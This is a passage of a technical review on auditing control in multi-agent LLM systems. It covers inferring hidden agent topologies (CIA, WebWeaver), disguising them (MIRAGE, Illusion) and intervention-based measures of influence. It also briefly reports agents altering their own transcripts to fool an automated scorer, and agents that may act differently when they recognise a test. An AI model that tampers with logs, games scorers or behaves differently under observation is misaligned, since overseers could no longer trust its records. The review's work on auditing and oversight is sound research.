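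Luo and colleagues needed only a rough filter, and their main result held after they applied it. Of the 37 features on which agents resembled their owners, 36 remained significant under the first rule and 32 under the second. Among the half of the 4,197 agents with the most regular timing, 26 of the 43 features were still significant. An agent can therefore keep a regular schedule and still reflect its owner. Timing may reveal when an owner intervenes, but it reveals little about how the owner configured the agent.

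### How many owners?

The best-known estimate is that about 17,000 human accounts stood behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Li attributes it to Wiz, a security company that found the site's database unprotected. A count from the database is probably the best evidence for the number of registered agents, but it is weak evidence about the agents in the graph. The site did not limit how fast a person could register agents, and the great majority never posted. When Luo and colleagues collected their data on 2 February, the site displayed a count of about 1.6 million agents, of which only 20,894 had posted.

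Li's own data are more useful for active agents. They contain 18,651 owner accounts and 55,932 agents that had posted or commented, an average of at most three agents per account, though some accounts could have many more. Li also grouped agents whose names differed only in a number or a common ending such as "bot". Among 22,020 agents from the earlier part of the study, 6,823 belonged to 1,448 such groups, the largest with 167 members. If each group had a single owner and everyone else had one agent, there would be 16,645 owners. Similar names are weak evidence of a shared owner, though, because strangers can easily choose them.

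There may also be fewer people than owner accounts. About 31 per cent of the accounts had no followers, which suggests that people created some of them just to register agents.

### Merging agents by owner

If one person runs several agents, an auditor may want to treat the agents as a single node. In the earlier example, edges run from the author to each of the twelve commenters.

| Owners | Nodes after merging | Edges | Global reaching centrality |
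|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen different people | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| One person owns nine commenters | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| The author's owner also owns nine commenters | 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, only three commenters are independent of the author's owner, although the author seemed to have an audience of twelve. Global reaching centrality is the same in every row because each graph is a star.

Measures based on message share respond better to merging accounts that share an operator. The four accounts that wrote 32 per cent of the comments add 0.03 to the concentration index when counted separately. If one operator ran all four, merging them would raise their contribution to 0.105.

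Merging can also create return edges. Suppose one of an owner's agents comments on a stranger's post, and the stranger comments on a post by another of the owner's agents. After merging, the graph shows the owner and the stranger commenting on each other's posts, although no two agents did so.

More seriously, merging can remove the evidence of control the auditor was looking for. If thirteen agents never interact and one person directs nine of them, merging leaves five unconnected nodes and a score of 0. Adding the owner as a fourteenth node, with an edge to each of the nine agents, gives a score of 0.69. A separate owner node is therefore better for showing who can direct whom, although merging is better for counting independent voices. An owner may set up an agent and then ignore it, however, so registration alone is not enough evidence for an edge.

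### What identity records must contain

For either approach, the auditor first needs to link each agent to its owner. On Moltbook, owners claim their agents by posting a tweet, and Luo and colleagues found a linked Twitter account for 85 per cent of the agents that had posted. The auditor then has to work out which accounts belong to the same person, and public Twitter profiles are rarely enough for that.

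The records should also identify who sent each post. According to Li, anyone who had an agent's access key could post as that agent, and the unprotected database exposed about 1.5 million keys. Merging agents by registered owner would attribute an intruder's posts to the owner.

Missing author names need separate treatment. In Li's data, 39 per cent of comments had no author name. If a program merged these into one "unknown" node, that node would have more comments than any other. Price and colleagues had a similar problem with 16 posts that together had over two million upvotes, and left them out of their counts for individual agents.

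A company that runs its own agents can keep better records than a public forum. It can log which employee started each agent, edited its configuration or sent it a prompt, and use those events to add the owner's edges to the graph.

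## Concealed wiring: inferring and disguising the structure of agent systems

A company can keep good records of its agents but refuse to show those records to outsiders. Since 2025, several research groups have studied whether an outsider can infer from the agents' text alone which agents send messages to which, and whether the company can prevent this.

### Why owners hide the structure

*IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a system's topology (the pattern of links between its agents) as part of its intellectual property, along with the number of agents, their instructions and their tools. Finding a good topology takes a lot of design work and computation, and a bad one can make a group perform worse than a single agent. Copying a known design takes very little effort. Commercial developers therefore usually let users send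 a request to the first agent and read the last agent's answer, but hide everything in between.

Owners also have a security reason to conceal the wiring. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, point out that an attacker who knows the links can target the agents with many incoming links or high betweenness. An auditor may use the same measures to find the agents that matter, so a graph that helps the auditor also helps the attacker. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, found that secrecy alone is weak protection, because cooperative agents reveal much of the structure in their answers.

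An auditor without trustworthy records of the edges has to infer the network's structure, as an attacker does. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that missing or detached logs are normal in realistic deployments, especially when several parties run a system together. Logs can also be wrong. In July 2026, agents altered entries in some of their transcripts.

One partial remedy is implicit execution tracing, which leaves a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. An auditor who holds the keys can estimate which agent wrote which passage. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) describes tests of the method on groups arranged as stars, chains and trees, and on transcripts with missing or unreliable labels. *Auditable Agents* reports agent-level attribution of 21.5 to 24.5 per cent when all identifying data are removed, compared with at most 4.2 per cent for other methods. The method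 also recovers the order of the agents' passages, but not the links between the agents. If the director's passage comes first, followed by a lead's and then a worker's, the director may have instructed the worker through the lead or written to both.

### What an observer can recover

Wang and colleagues sent queries that prompted agents to reveal details about themselves, and read only the final answers. On 810 synthetic applications, they report 92 per cent success in recovering the system's architecture "in most cases". The method depends on agents naming one another. In *WebWeaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy fell almost to zero when they filtered out the agents' identifiers.

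Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CIA*, used the content of the agents' outputs instead to infer which agents are linked. An agent that reads another's output tends to reuse its ideas and terms, so the outputs of linked agents should be more alike than those of unlinked ones. The observer gets the system to include the intermediate agents' outputs in its final answer, then scores how similar each pair of agents' outputs are.

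Agents that run on the same model and work on the same task produce similar outputs even when they are not linked, which makes the links harder to infer. The method therefore learns to separate what all the outputs share from what is specific to each one. It also uses a language model's most confident guesses about the links as rough training data.

Two numbers describe how well such a method does. The first, AUC, is the probability that a real link gets a higher score than a pair without a link, so guessing gives 0.5. The second compares the predicted graph with the true one, edge by edge:

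Edge F1 = 2 × correct edges / (predicted edges + true edges)

Wu and colleagues tested three automatic methods of designing agent groups on four sets of tasks, giving twelve settings that each averaged between three and seven agents. AUC averaged 0.87 (range 0.76 to 0.99), and edge F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. Without the correction for shared content, AUC was 0.51 to 0.63. GPT-5, when simply asked to rate every pair, averaged 0.61.

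The F1 figures are less impressive because the graphs were small and dense. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, one design method gave groups of five agents an average of 8.2 edges out of the ten possible without a cycle. An observer who knows the order of the outputs could draw all ten and score about 0.90, while CIA scored 0.77. Drawing every possible edge beats CIA in most of the twelve settings. It scores lower than CIA on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the same design method gave seven agents only 9 of 21 possible edges. The rule would score 0.60 there, and CIA scored 0.78.

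Xiong and colleagues assumed that the observer controls one agent in the group, as one university might in a shared research project. The observer sees the messages this agent receives, without the senders' names. A trained classifier identifies the senders by their style, and did so with an F1 of 0.88 to 0.98 on four sets of tasks. To find links beyond this agent's own, the observer either gets neighbouring agents to pass on their message histories or uses a model trained on known graphs to predict them. Edge F1 was 0.87 to 1.00 with the histories and 0.79 to 0.82 without them. Accuracy stayed high in groups of up to 20 agents.

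If part of the log is reliable, an auditor could use the same idea by training a classifier on the reliable part and applying it to the rest. But every agent in these experiments had a different role prompt, and nine workers with the same prompt would probably be much harder to tell apart.

### The hierarchy that the method adds

The way CIA assigns direction is a serious problem for measuring hierarchy. It draws every edge from the agent whose output comes earlier to the one whose output comes later, so no cycle can form. Every inferred graph with at least one edge therefore has a Krackhardt hierarchy and a flow hierarchy of 1, whoever is in charge.

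Suppose four equal agents discuss a question, and each one reads and answers all the others. The true graph has edges both ways between every pair, and its global reaching centrality is 0. If CIA finds a link between every pair, the inferred graph looks like a chain of command that follows speaking order, from first to last, and its global reaching centrality is 0.67.

The model that Xiong and colleagues use to fill in missing links treats links as undirected, so it can't show which of two agents instructs the other. An auditor who replaced each link with a pair of edges, one in each direction, would get a hierarchy score of 0 for any connected group.

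### Disguising the structure

MIRAGE, a defence built by He and colleagues, lets agents work over their real links but shows outsiders rewritten text that suggests different ones. With one of the design methods that Wu and colleagues had used, CIA's AUC was 0.64 to 0.68 under MIRAGE, compared with 0.76 to 0.86 in the original study. Task accuracy changed little. The observer still did better than guessing.

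MIRAGE works only if outsiders never see the original messages. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the messages have already leaked, in order, and that an observer wants to reconstruct the links from them. It aims to make this harder without changing the system's answers. The method adds messages between agents that had no link, and keeps only additions that seem to have little effect. The added messages should also be hard to tell from real ones.

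The experiments covered chains, trees and stars of agents on MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. All the agents in a group ran on the same small open model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 3.5 9B. The two models, three shapes and three question sets made 18 settings, each with 100 test questions and up to three added links.

Cheung and colleagues scored the reconstructions by edge F1 and by graph similarity, which falls as more changes are needed to turn one graph into the other. They used the "oracle" form of CIA to represent the strongest attack, and also asked GPT-5.4 to infer the links directly.

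| Observer's method and score | Without disguise | With disguise |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, edge F1 | Over 0.87 | 0.62 |
| CIA, graph similarity | Over 0.94 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4, edge F1 | Over 0.62 | Below 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4, graph similarity | Over 0.82 | Below 0.66 |

Trying to filter out the disguise's added messages first made CIA less accurate. One filter used a language model as a judge, and another discarded the messages least similar to the task. Both removed many real messages, even though the second was given the number to remove, and CIA's edge F1 fell to about 0.50.

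Adding links used a moderate number of extra tokens. The first three lowered CIA's F1 by 30 per cent and used about 1,000 tokens. The next three used about another 1,000 but lowered F1 by only a further 16 per cent.

### How similar was the behaviour?

To check that the added messages didn't change the system's behavior, Cheung and colleagues ran each question ten times with them and ten times without. They then measured how much more the answers differed between conditions than within the same condition. The result is 0 if the added messages make no difference, and the team had decided in advance to accept anything reliably within 0.05 of 0. All 18 settings passed.

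Passing this test doesn't rule out a change. In four settings, the 90 per cent confidence interval lay entirely above zero, which suggests a small but real difference.

The other check was accuracy, and in 16 of the 18 settings the data ruled out a loss of more than five percentage points. The two exceptions were the star networks on GPQA, where accuracy fell from 28.8 to 26.8 per cent with Llama and from 73.6 to 71.4 per cent with Qwen, though these losses could be due to chance.

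More surprisingly, some groups became more accurate. The Llama chain rose from 82.1 to 86.5 per cent on GSM8K and from 60.0 to 63.5 per cent on MMLU, and in both cases the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. These settings also passed the accuracy test, which detects only harm. But messages that help a group answer correctly affect its behaviour, so they aren't padding in the strict sense. An auditor who deleted them as decoys would also remove some real influence.

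Both checks also test only the final answer. An added message could change how two agents in the middle divide the work without changing that answer, and someone auditing control would want to know about the change.

Illusion also worked on MetaGPT, an existing system in which agents play a product manager, an architect, an engineer and a tester. The observer's accuracy fell substantially, while the share of programming tasks that MetaGPT solved went from 73.4 to 73.3 per cent. This result is better evidence of practical use than the results from the artificial groups, but it covers only one system with four roles.

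### Inferred and recorded graphs

These experiments show that agent systems can behave in nearly the same way and still have quite different apparent graphs. A graph inferred from text is therefore weaker evidence than one recorded by the infrastructure (the software that carries the messages). Inferring a graph from text requires guessing the sender from style and the link from shared vocabulary.

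MIRAGE changes only what outsiders see, so an internal log of deliveries would still contain the real links. The auditor needs the log from before the rewriting, since the version prepared for outsiders would be misleading. Illusion, however, adds messages that actually travel between agents, so an accurate log would include them and a hierarchy score would count them as ordinary edges.

For a system like Illusion, the auditor therefore also needs the owner's list of links that exist only for disguise, and some way to check it, because an owner could hide a real line of command from the score by putting it on the list. An intervention test that blocks the listed messages could check the list directly.

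### What nobody has tested

None of these studies reports how a hierarchy score changes when the observer gets some edges wrong. Edge F1 is a poor substitute for this measurement, as the thirteen-agent tree shows.

| Inferred graph | Edge F1 | Global reaching centrality | Highest reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve edges correct | 1 | 0.94 | Director |
| Director's edge to one lead missing | 0.96 | 0.60 | Director |
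| Director's edges to all three leads missing | 0.86 | 0.21 | Three leads |
| Three false edges from the director to workers | 0.89 | 0.94 | Director |
| Three false edges, from each lead to those after it | 0.89 | 0.85 | Director |
| Director and one worker swapped | 0.67 | 0.94 | The worker |

An F1 of 0.86 is about as good as CIA's best results, but a graph with that score can be missing the director. In the last row, the hierarchy score is exactly right even though the wrong agent is in charge. Graph similarity would also be perfect there, because it doesn't depend on which agent is which.

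Illusion adds a link only if the graph stays free of cycles, so Krackhardt's hierarchy and flow hierarchy remain at 1 if they were 1 before. Global reaching centrality can fall, but the tree's score can't drop below 0.54, however many links the owner adds. This is because the director still reaches all twelve other agents, and in a graph without cycles the thirteen agents can reach at most 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 0 others. The limit holds only if the record is complete. A graph inferred from text can also miss real edges, and then the score can go much lower.

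CIA, MIRAGE and Illusion all assume a graph without cycles, so it is also unknown how well any of them would work with ordinary return messages. Cheung and colleagues list changing topologies and stronger observers among the cases they have yet to study.

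## Measuring control by intervention: agent-removal and message-blocking experiments

Even a complete log can't show who controls whom, because obeyed and ignored messages can produce the same graph. Intervention tests can distinguish between the two.

### One star network, several balances of power

A study of conformity shows how much a message graph can leave out. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven language-model agents judge 448 claims that the website Snopes had already fact-checked. In one version, the agents form a star. Six of them each send the hub a verdict, a confidence level between 0 and 1 and a short reason, and the hub's final verdict counts as the group's. With 0 for "true" and 1 for "false", this formula produces the final verdict:

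Score = (α × C × V + (1 − α) × sum of c × v) / (α × C + (1 − α) × sum of c)

V and C are the hub's own verdict and confidence, and v and c are those of each of its six peers. The group answers "false" if the score is at least 0.5. The parameter α sets how much the hub relies on itself. The table's second and third columns assume equal confidence, and the accuracy figures are for GPT-4o.

| α | Hub's share of the weight | Peers needed to outvote the hub | Hub's accuracy |
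|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Hub has no vote | 69% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 4 of 6 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 4 of 6 | 77% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 5 of 6 | 82% |
| 1 | 100% | Impossible | 77% |

Every row has the same six edges into the hub, so the hierarchy scores are also the same. Global reaching centrality, for example, is always 0.03. But according to the formula, the peers have all the power in the first row and none in the last.

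The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the formula. The hub's accuracy drops as α increases from 0.75 to 1 in all three models tested, although Han and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with α. The peers answer without hearing from anyone, so α shouldn't affect them, yet their accuracy ranges from 65 to 77 per cent across the five rows. Some of the hub's improvement may therefore be noise.

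Even α doesn't fully describe who has influence. When α is 1, the hub's prompt still contains the peers' reports, which may change the hub's initial verdict. To find out, an auditor would have to alter a report and check whether the hub's verdict changes.

### Task scores and other agents' actions

Most intervention experiments on groups of AI agents measure the change in task score, such as the share of questions the group gets right. This change does not measure control. If the director tells a lead to write a report in French instead of English, and the grader accepts both, the director has changed the lead's work but not the score. Conversely, a worker whose only job is to submit the finished report can bring the score to zero by stopping, without changing what anyone else does.

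A hierarchy monitor needs the effect on other agents' actions, such as the tasks they start, the tools they call and the instructions they pass on. One way to express it, for a single situation in which all other inputs stay the same, is:

Effect of agent i on agent j = ½ × sum over j's possible actions of |probability before the change to i − probability after it|

Suppose a lead starts task A in 80 per cent of runs and task B in 20 per cent. After the auditor alters the director's instruction, the lead starts A in 10 per cent and B in 90 per cent. The effect is ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. It would be 0 if the lead still started A in 80 per cent of runs and B in 20 per cent.

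Measured this way, an agent's reach is the share of other agents whose actions change when its decisions change. In the thirteen-agent tree, global reaching centrality is 0.94, the same as when only orders are counted. It stays at 0.94 if the workers send acknowledgements that nobody acts on. If the leads ignore the director and set the workers' tasks themselves, the score drops to 0.21, although the messages may look the same. The score therefore changes when control changes and is unaffected by messages that don't alter control, as a measure of control should be, provided that the auditor can estimate the effects accurately.

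### Removing or replacing an agent

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) compares several ways to measure each agent's contribution to a group. The groups had four or five workers, and some also had an orchestrator that assigned the work and wrote the final answer. The tasks were crafting items in a game based on Minecraft, office work, research in a fixed collection of documents, and programming. In the main experiments, all the agents ran on GPT-5.4.

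The results depended heavily on whether the researchers removed an agent, ran it on a different model, or gave it a better prompt. They also asked a language model to predict the effect of a removal without carrying it out. The table shows how evenly importance was spread across agents in the crafting game, on a scale from 0 (one agent has all the importance) to 1 (all agents have the same amount). "Centralised" groups communicate only through the orchestrator, while workers in "hybrid" groups also talk to one another.

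| Intervention | Centralised | Hybrid | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent | 0.58 | 0.60 | 2.17 million |
| Ask a model to predict the removal | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 million |
| Replace the agent's model | 0.93 | 0.82 | 1.51 million |
| Improve the agent's prompt | 0.81 | 0.73 | 8.13 million |

Removing agents makes a few of them look very important because the group can't work without someone in their roles. Replacing an agent keeps the role and changes only who fills it, so importance is more evenly spread. Replacement is usually closer to what an auditor wants when measuring control, because a group can depend on something that doesn't control it, such as its electricity supply.

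The programming groups show the same problem with removal. Only the coder could edit the program, so groups without a coder had little or no success, and Lu and colleagues call the coder an essential agent. But the planner could tell the coder what to write. A removal test scored by working programs will rank the coder high even if the planner makes all the decisions.

An auditor's ranking of agents by importance would also depend on the type of score used. In a group of medical agents, Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind the specialist doctors. Diagnostic accuracy fell slightly, but the score for ethical reasoning rose by 0.06, more than after any other replacement.

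Asking a model to predict the effects of removing agents took little compute but was unreliable. In the crafting game, its predictions disagreed with real runs in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because it predicted success when the group failed. More capable models weren't consistently better. In centralised groups, the predictions ranked the combinations of agents moderately well but were far off on success rates, and in hybrid groups even the ranking was close to random. An auditor shouldn't expect a model to reliably work out from a log what would have happened without an agent.

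### Leave-one-out, Shapley and parallel relays

Removing agents one at a time can miss those that have a substitute. Lu and colleagues therefore compared this approach with three that also test smaller groups. They record the change that a removal causes, so a useful agent gets a negative number. With the sign reversed, the two main formulas are:

Leave-one-out = score of the full group − score without the agent

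Shapley value = average rise in the score when the agent joins, over all the orders in which the group could assemble

The Owen value is like the Shapley value, but it divides the agents into teams and counts only the orders in which each team's members arrive consecutively. For the Myerson value, agents can contribute jointly only if they are connected by links within the assembled group.

In the example where three parallel relays hid the director from path-based scores, the experiment's score is 1 if the director's orders reach the leads and 0 otherwise. The orders get through only if the director and at least one relay are present. Removing the director stops the orders, so its leave-one-out value is 1. Removing any one relay changes nothing, so each relay's value is 0.

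The Shapley value averages over the 24 orders in which these four can join. The director's arrival makes the difference in the 18 orders where at least one relay is already there, so the director gets 3/4. A given relay makes the difference only in the 2 orders where it arrives second, just after the director, so each relay gets 1/12.

| Method | Director (one relay) | The relay | Director (three relays) | Each relay |
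|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| Owen, with the relays as a team | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Myerson | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/12 |

The leave-one-out scores of zero are correct in the sense that the group can lose any one relay. But an auditor who switched off all three relays because each scored zero would cut the director off from everyone else. The Shapley value avoids that mistake, but the director's value rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when an engineer adds two spare relays, even though the director's control is unchanged. With a single relay, all four methods give the relay and the director the same score.

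Changing an agent's decisions works better here than removing the agent. If the auditor replaces the director's order with a different one, the leads do different work, no matter how many relays there are. Replacing a relay with another program that forwards messages changes nothing. The same swap can show whether a language model in the middle only forwards orders or also makes decisions.

Leave-one-out often approximates the Shapley ranking well. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the intervention, and leave-one-out used about one-twelfth to one-half as many tokens. The main exception was the office groups, where the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.50 because two workers had identical roles and so were redundant.

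### Blocking one message edge

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, test edges instead of agents. Their method, E2-Explainer, blocks the message from one agent to another, keeps the agents, prompts and other edges the same, and runs the group again. It measures two things:

Task effect = task score with the edge − task score without it, or 0 if this is negative

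Stability effect = entropy of the answers without the edge − entropy with it, or 0 if this is negative

Entropy here measures how much the final answers vary over five runs. The method groups answers with the same meaning into classes and calculates entropy as −Σ p log p, where p is each class's share of the runs. The entropy is 0 if all five runs give the same answer, and 0.67 if three give one answer and two give another. The value of the edge is a weighted sum of the two effects, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

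Blocking a message is a real intervention, but neither the task effect nor the stability effect measures control. If one agent's message misleads all the others and lowers the score, blocking it raises the score, so the task effect is 0, the same as for a message that nobody reads. The stability effect can also miss a message's influence. If the group gives the same wrong answer in all five runs, and a different wrong answer in all five once the auditor blocks a message, both effects are 0 even though the message determined the answer every time.

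An auditor can avoid both problems by still blocking messages but recording the recipient's next action instead of the group's score. Altering a message is often better than blocking it, because blocking an order to carry on as planned doesn't reveal the order's influence.

Li and colleagues wanted to save tokens, so the task score was a sensible outcome to measure. They used the edge values to train a second program to predict which links a group can do without. They tested it on groups designed by four automatic methods, using six sets of questions and programming tasks and a small model, Qwen3-8B. Token use fell in all 24 combinations of method and task set, and the average reduction for each method was between 20 and 26 per cent. Accuracy rose in 16 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in seven.

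These results suggest that many logged edges make little difference to the task, so a graph of all messages probably overstates how much agents depend on each other. But single-edge tests, like leave-one-out, give each parallel relay a value of zero because the other relays still deliver the message. An auditor who deleted every zero-value edge would wrongly conclude that nobody gives the leads orders.

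### Sensitivity of one agent's action to another's state

Some groups allow a more direct measurement of influence on actions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, trained three simulated agents to push a box past obstacles to a target. Each agent is a neural network that takes in positions and speeds, including those of the other two agents, and chooses a direction. The researchers calculated how much a tiny change in one agent's state would change another's action:

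S(i, j) = size of the gradient of agent i's action with respect to agent j's state

Net influence of agent i = sum over the other agents j of S(j, i) − S(i, j)

Suppose agent 1's state has an effect of 0.5 on agent 2's action and 0.4 on agent 3's, while each of their states has an effect of 0.1 on agent 1's action. If agents 2 and 3 affect each other equally, the net influences of agents 1, 2 and 3 are 0.7, −0.4 and −0.3, which add up to zero, as net influences always do.

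In one scenario with 50 time steps, agent 1 had the highest net influence while the group pushed the box upwards (steps 0 to 11). Agent 2 led while they moved it through a gap and turned left (steps 12 to 37), and agent 1 led again on the way to the target. When the target was on the right, agent 3 led the turn instead. Leadership also depended on the networks' random starting values. With six different starting values in the first scenario, agent 1 led throughout in three cases, and the leader changed during the other three. Tests run a few steps apart can therefore give different results for which agent is leading.

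This method measures the right kind of outcome, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that gives orders from one that is in the way. A parked car strongly affects how a driver steers, and the agent nearest the box may have a large effect on the others for the same reason, whether or not it leads them. The subtraction also hides mutual influence, because two agents that respond strongly to each other can both have scores near zero.

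The evidence that hierarchies emerged is also weaker than it sounds. Chen and colleagues call one agent a leader and another a follower whenever the first has a higher net influence, however small the difference. Net influence values are almost never exactly equal, so nearly any group would have a hierarchy by this rule. The changes of leader are more informative because they match the phases of the task.

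To use this formula, an auditor needs access to the networks, and the inputs must be able to change by tiny amounts. A written instruction can't change from "delete the file" to "keep the file" in infinitely small steps. With language models, the practical equivalent is to replace one instruction with another and compare the recipient's actions.

### When two inputs act together

An auditor who can't intervene may look for statistical patterns in the log instead. Comparing what a lead does after the director writes with what it does at other times is a simple version of this. A more general tool is transfer entropy, which James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, define as follows:

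Transfer entropy from X to Y = information that X's past gives about Y's present, given Y's own past

The transfer entropy from the director to a lead is above zero if the director's past messages and the lead's own past together predict the lead's next action better than the lead's past alone. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

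Pairwise statistics of this kind can miss control completely. Suppose two leads each send a worker "yes" or "no" at random, and the worker publishes a file if exactly one of them says yes (an exclusive-or rule). The worker publishes half the time whether the first lead says yes or no, so that lead's message alone carries no information about the action. The same is true of the second lead's message. Together, the two messages carry one bit, because they determine the action exactly. A graph built from pairwise transfer entropy would show no links among the three agents.

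Transfer entropy can also attribute a joint effect to one agent. In another example from James and colleagues, Y's next value is the exclusive-or of the last values of X and Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is one bit, which seems to attribute all the information in Y's next value to X. But X's past alone doesn't help predict that value, so one could just as well condition on X's past and attribute the whole bit to Y's past.

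Dividing the information into four parts explains both errors:

Information from two inputs together = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either input, and synergistic information only from both together. Transfer entropy is the sum of the unique and synergistic information. *Intrinsic* transfer entropy, a later variant, leaves out synergy. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) concludes that there is no synergy if the two values are equal. James and colleagues noted in 2015 that researchers had no generally accepted way to measure unique information.

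*Causation entropy* is transfer entropy that also conditions on the past of other agents. In the example with two leads, it equals one bit for each lead, so it detects the influence but counts a single bit twice. With the three parallel relays, however, it is zero for every relay and for the director, because any relay's record already contains the order.

An intervention can also miss a lead's effect when inputs act together. If the auditor replaces the first lead's messages with random ones and compares only the totals, the worker still publishes half the time, so the lead appears to have no effect. Yet the worker's action changes every time the auditor reverses one of the first lead's messages and keeps the second lead's message the same. The effect formula therefore compares situations in which all other inputs are the same.

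Each lead can reverse the outcome, but neither can choose it without knowing what the other has said. That formula still gives both leads an effect of 1, which could be mistaken for complete control. James and colleagues suspect that an existing measure based on interventions has a similar weakness. They recommend hypergraphs, in which one link can join three or more nodes. An auditor of thirteen agents could look for such joint effects by changing messages from two agents at a time, for all 78 pairs.

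### Coordination without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied groups whose members exchange no messages. In the main experiments, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they need to respond differently.

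One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's error (the total minus the target) predicts the next error better than the individual guesses do:

Synergy = information in the current error about the next error − sum of the information in each agent's guess about the next error

A positive result is evidence of synergy, but a negative result doesn't rule synergy out, because the sum counts redundant information once for every agent that carries it.

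Riedl compared three prompts. Groups given plain instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination between agents. Giving each agent a different personality led to stable differences in how the agents guessed. When the prompt also told the agents to think about what others might do, their guesses complemented one another in ways that served the goal. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) compares this instruction to a control dial for the group.

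A message graph of these groups has ten nodes and no edges, yet one agent's guess can change what all the others do next by changing the shared total. An auditor could detect this influence by altering one guess and observing the next round. The person who wrote the prompts also changed how all ten agents behaved, but a test that alters only agents or messages would not reveal that person's influence.

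### Common causes

Riedl's method also checks for accidental patterns by shifting the agents' records in time relative to one another. This keeps each agent's habits but breaks the alignment between agents. A link that is just as strong after the shift probably comes from those habits. If the link disappears, the agents did act in step, but they may only have been reacting to the same signal, so Riedl makes no claim about causal direction beyond the order of events.

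Agents can also act alike because they run on the same model. In one experiment by Han and colleagues, half of the hub's peers ran on the hub's model and half on another. The hub agreed more often with the peers that shared its model in all six combinations of models, by 7 to 13 percentage points. A GPT-3.5 hub agreed with 81 per cent of its GPT-3.5 peers and 69 per cent of its GPT-4o peers, although the GPT-4o peers were more accurate.

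Han and colleagues suggest that the hub is more receptive to reasoning like its own. That is possible, but two copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes without communicating, so agreement alone can't show which explanation is right. A better test would keep the claim and the hub the same, reverse the verdict in one peer's report, and measure how often the hub's verdict changes. If it changed more often when the peer ran the same model as the hub, that would be evidence of influence.

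An auditor can deal with common causes more generally by choosing at random when to intervene. If a coin toss decides whether the auditor alters the director's message, a client's email that prompts both the director and the lead can't affect that decision. Any consistent difference between the altered and unaltered runs must come from the alteration.

### Noise and cost

Language models often act differently in two runs with the same input, so a single comparison shows very little. Suppose a lead chooses task A in 80 per cent of runs whatever the director writes. If an auditor compares five normal runs with five altered ones, the number of runs in which the lead chooses A will still differ by two or more in 22 per cent of such comparisons. If the auditor counts each difference of that size as an edge, a network of 13 agents, which has 156 ordered pairs, would show about 35 false edges even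 if no agent affected another. One false edge is enough to distort a reachability score.

An auditor needs about 40 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 50 per cent at the usual significance level, and about 290 of each to detect a fall from 80 to 70 per cent. Weighting each edge by the size of its effect is therefore safer than deciding yes or no for every pair.

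The number of runs is still manageable for small groups, because one run with an altered director shows how all twelve other agents respond. Testing all thirteen agents 40 times each, plus 40 normal runs, takes 560 runs. An exact Shapley value would require testing all 8,192 combinations of agents, or 327,680 runs at the same rate, so a larger study would have to test a sample of the combinations.

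The auditor can instead replay a single step, which usually takes one model call rather than a full run. The auditor gives a lead the same context it had in the log, changes only the director's message, and records the next action. Replays also avoid the risk of giving a live system false instructions. However, they miss effects that pass through several agents, and they require a record of everything the lead had in its context.

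### Agents that react to the test

An intervention can change how a group behaves, so the result may not reflect who normally controls it. If the director is removed, a lead may notice that the director's orders are late and ask a colleague to take over. The work then continues and the director looks unimportant, even though the leads would have followed its orders had it been present. Altering an instruction instead of removing the director avoids this problem, as long as the new instruction is plausible.

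An agent may also recognise the test. It could then follow a strange order because it assumes an evaluator wants obedience, or refuse an order it would normally follow. The agents that altered their transcripts in July 2026 were trying to fool an automated scorer, so an auditor can't assume that agents will ignore a measurement they know about. None of the experiments above tests for this.

Alterations are harder to recognise if they are small, come at random times and resemble ordinary work. Real faults, such as crashes and lost messages, provide a partial check because nobody planned them. If a lead keeps to its task when a real message from the director goes missing but stops whenever an auditor blocks one, it may have noticed the auditor. However, faults rarely happen at random, and several agents may fail together, as the coordinators and many ordinary agents did on 12 July.

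## Legal limits on corporate pyramids: how owners responded to a cap on tiers

People also react to measurements they know about, and company law provides documented examples. The United States, Israel and South Korea have all restricted the shape of the graph of which companies own shares in which others. The owners of large groups had a lot of money at stake and had to report much of what they did to regulators or stock exchanges.

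### How a pyramid separates control from ownership

A control pyramid is a chain of companies in which each one holds enough shares in the next to decide its shareholder votes. Suppose a family owns 51 per cent of company A, and A owns 51 per cent of company B. The family decides how A votes, so it controls B. But it owns only 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26 per cent, of B's equity (the claim on its profits and assets). In a line of seven such companies, the family would control the last one while owning about 0.9 per cent of its equity.

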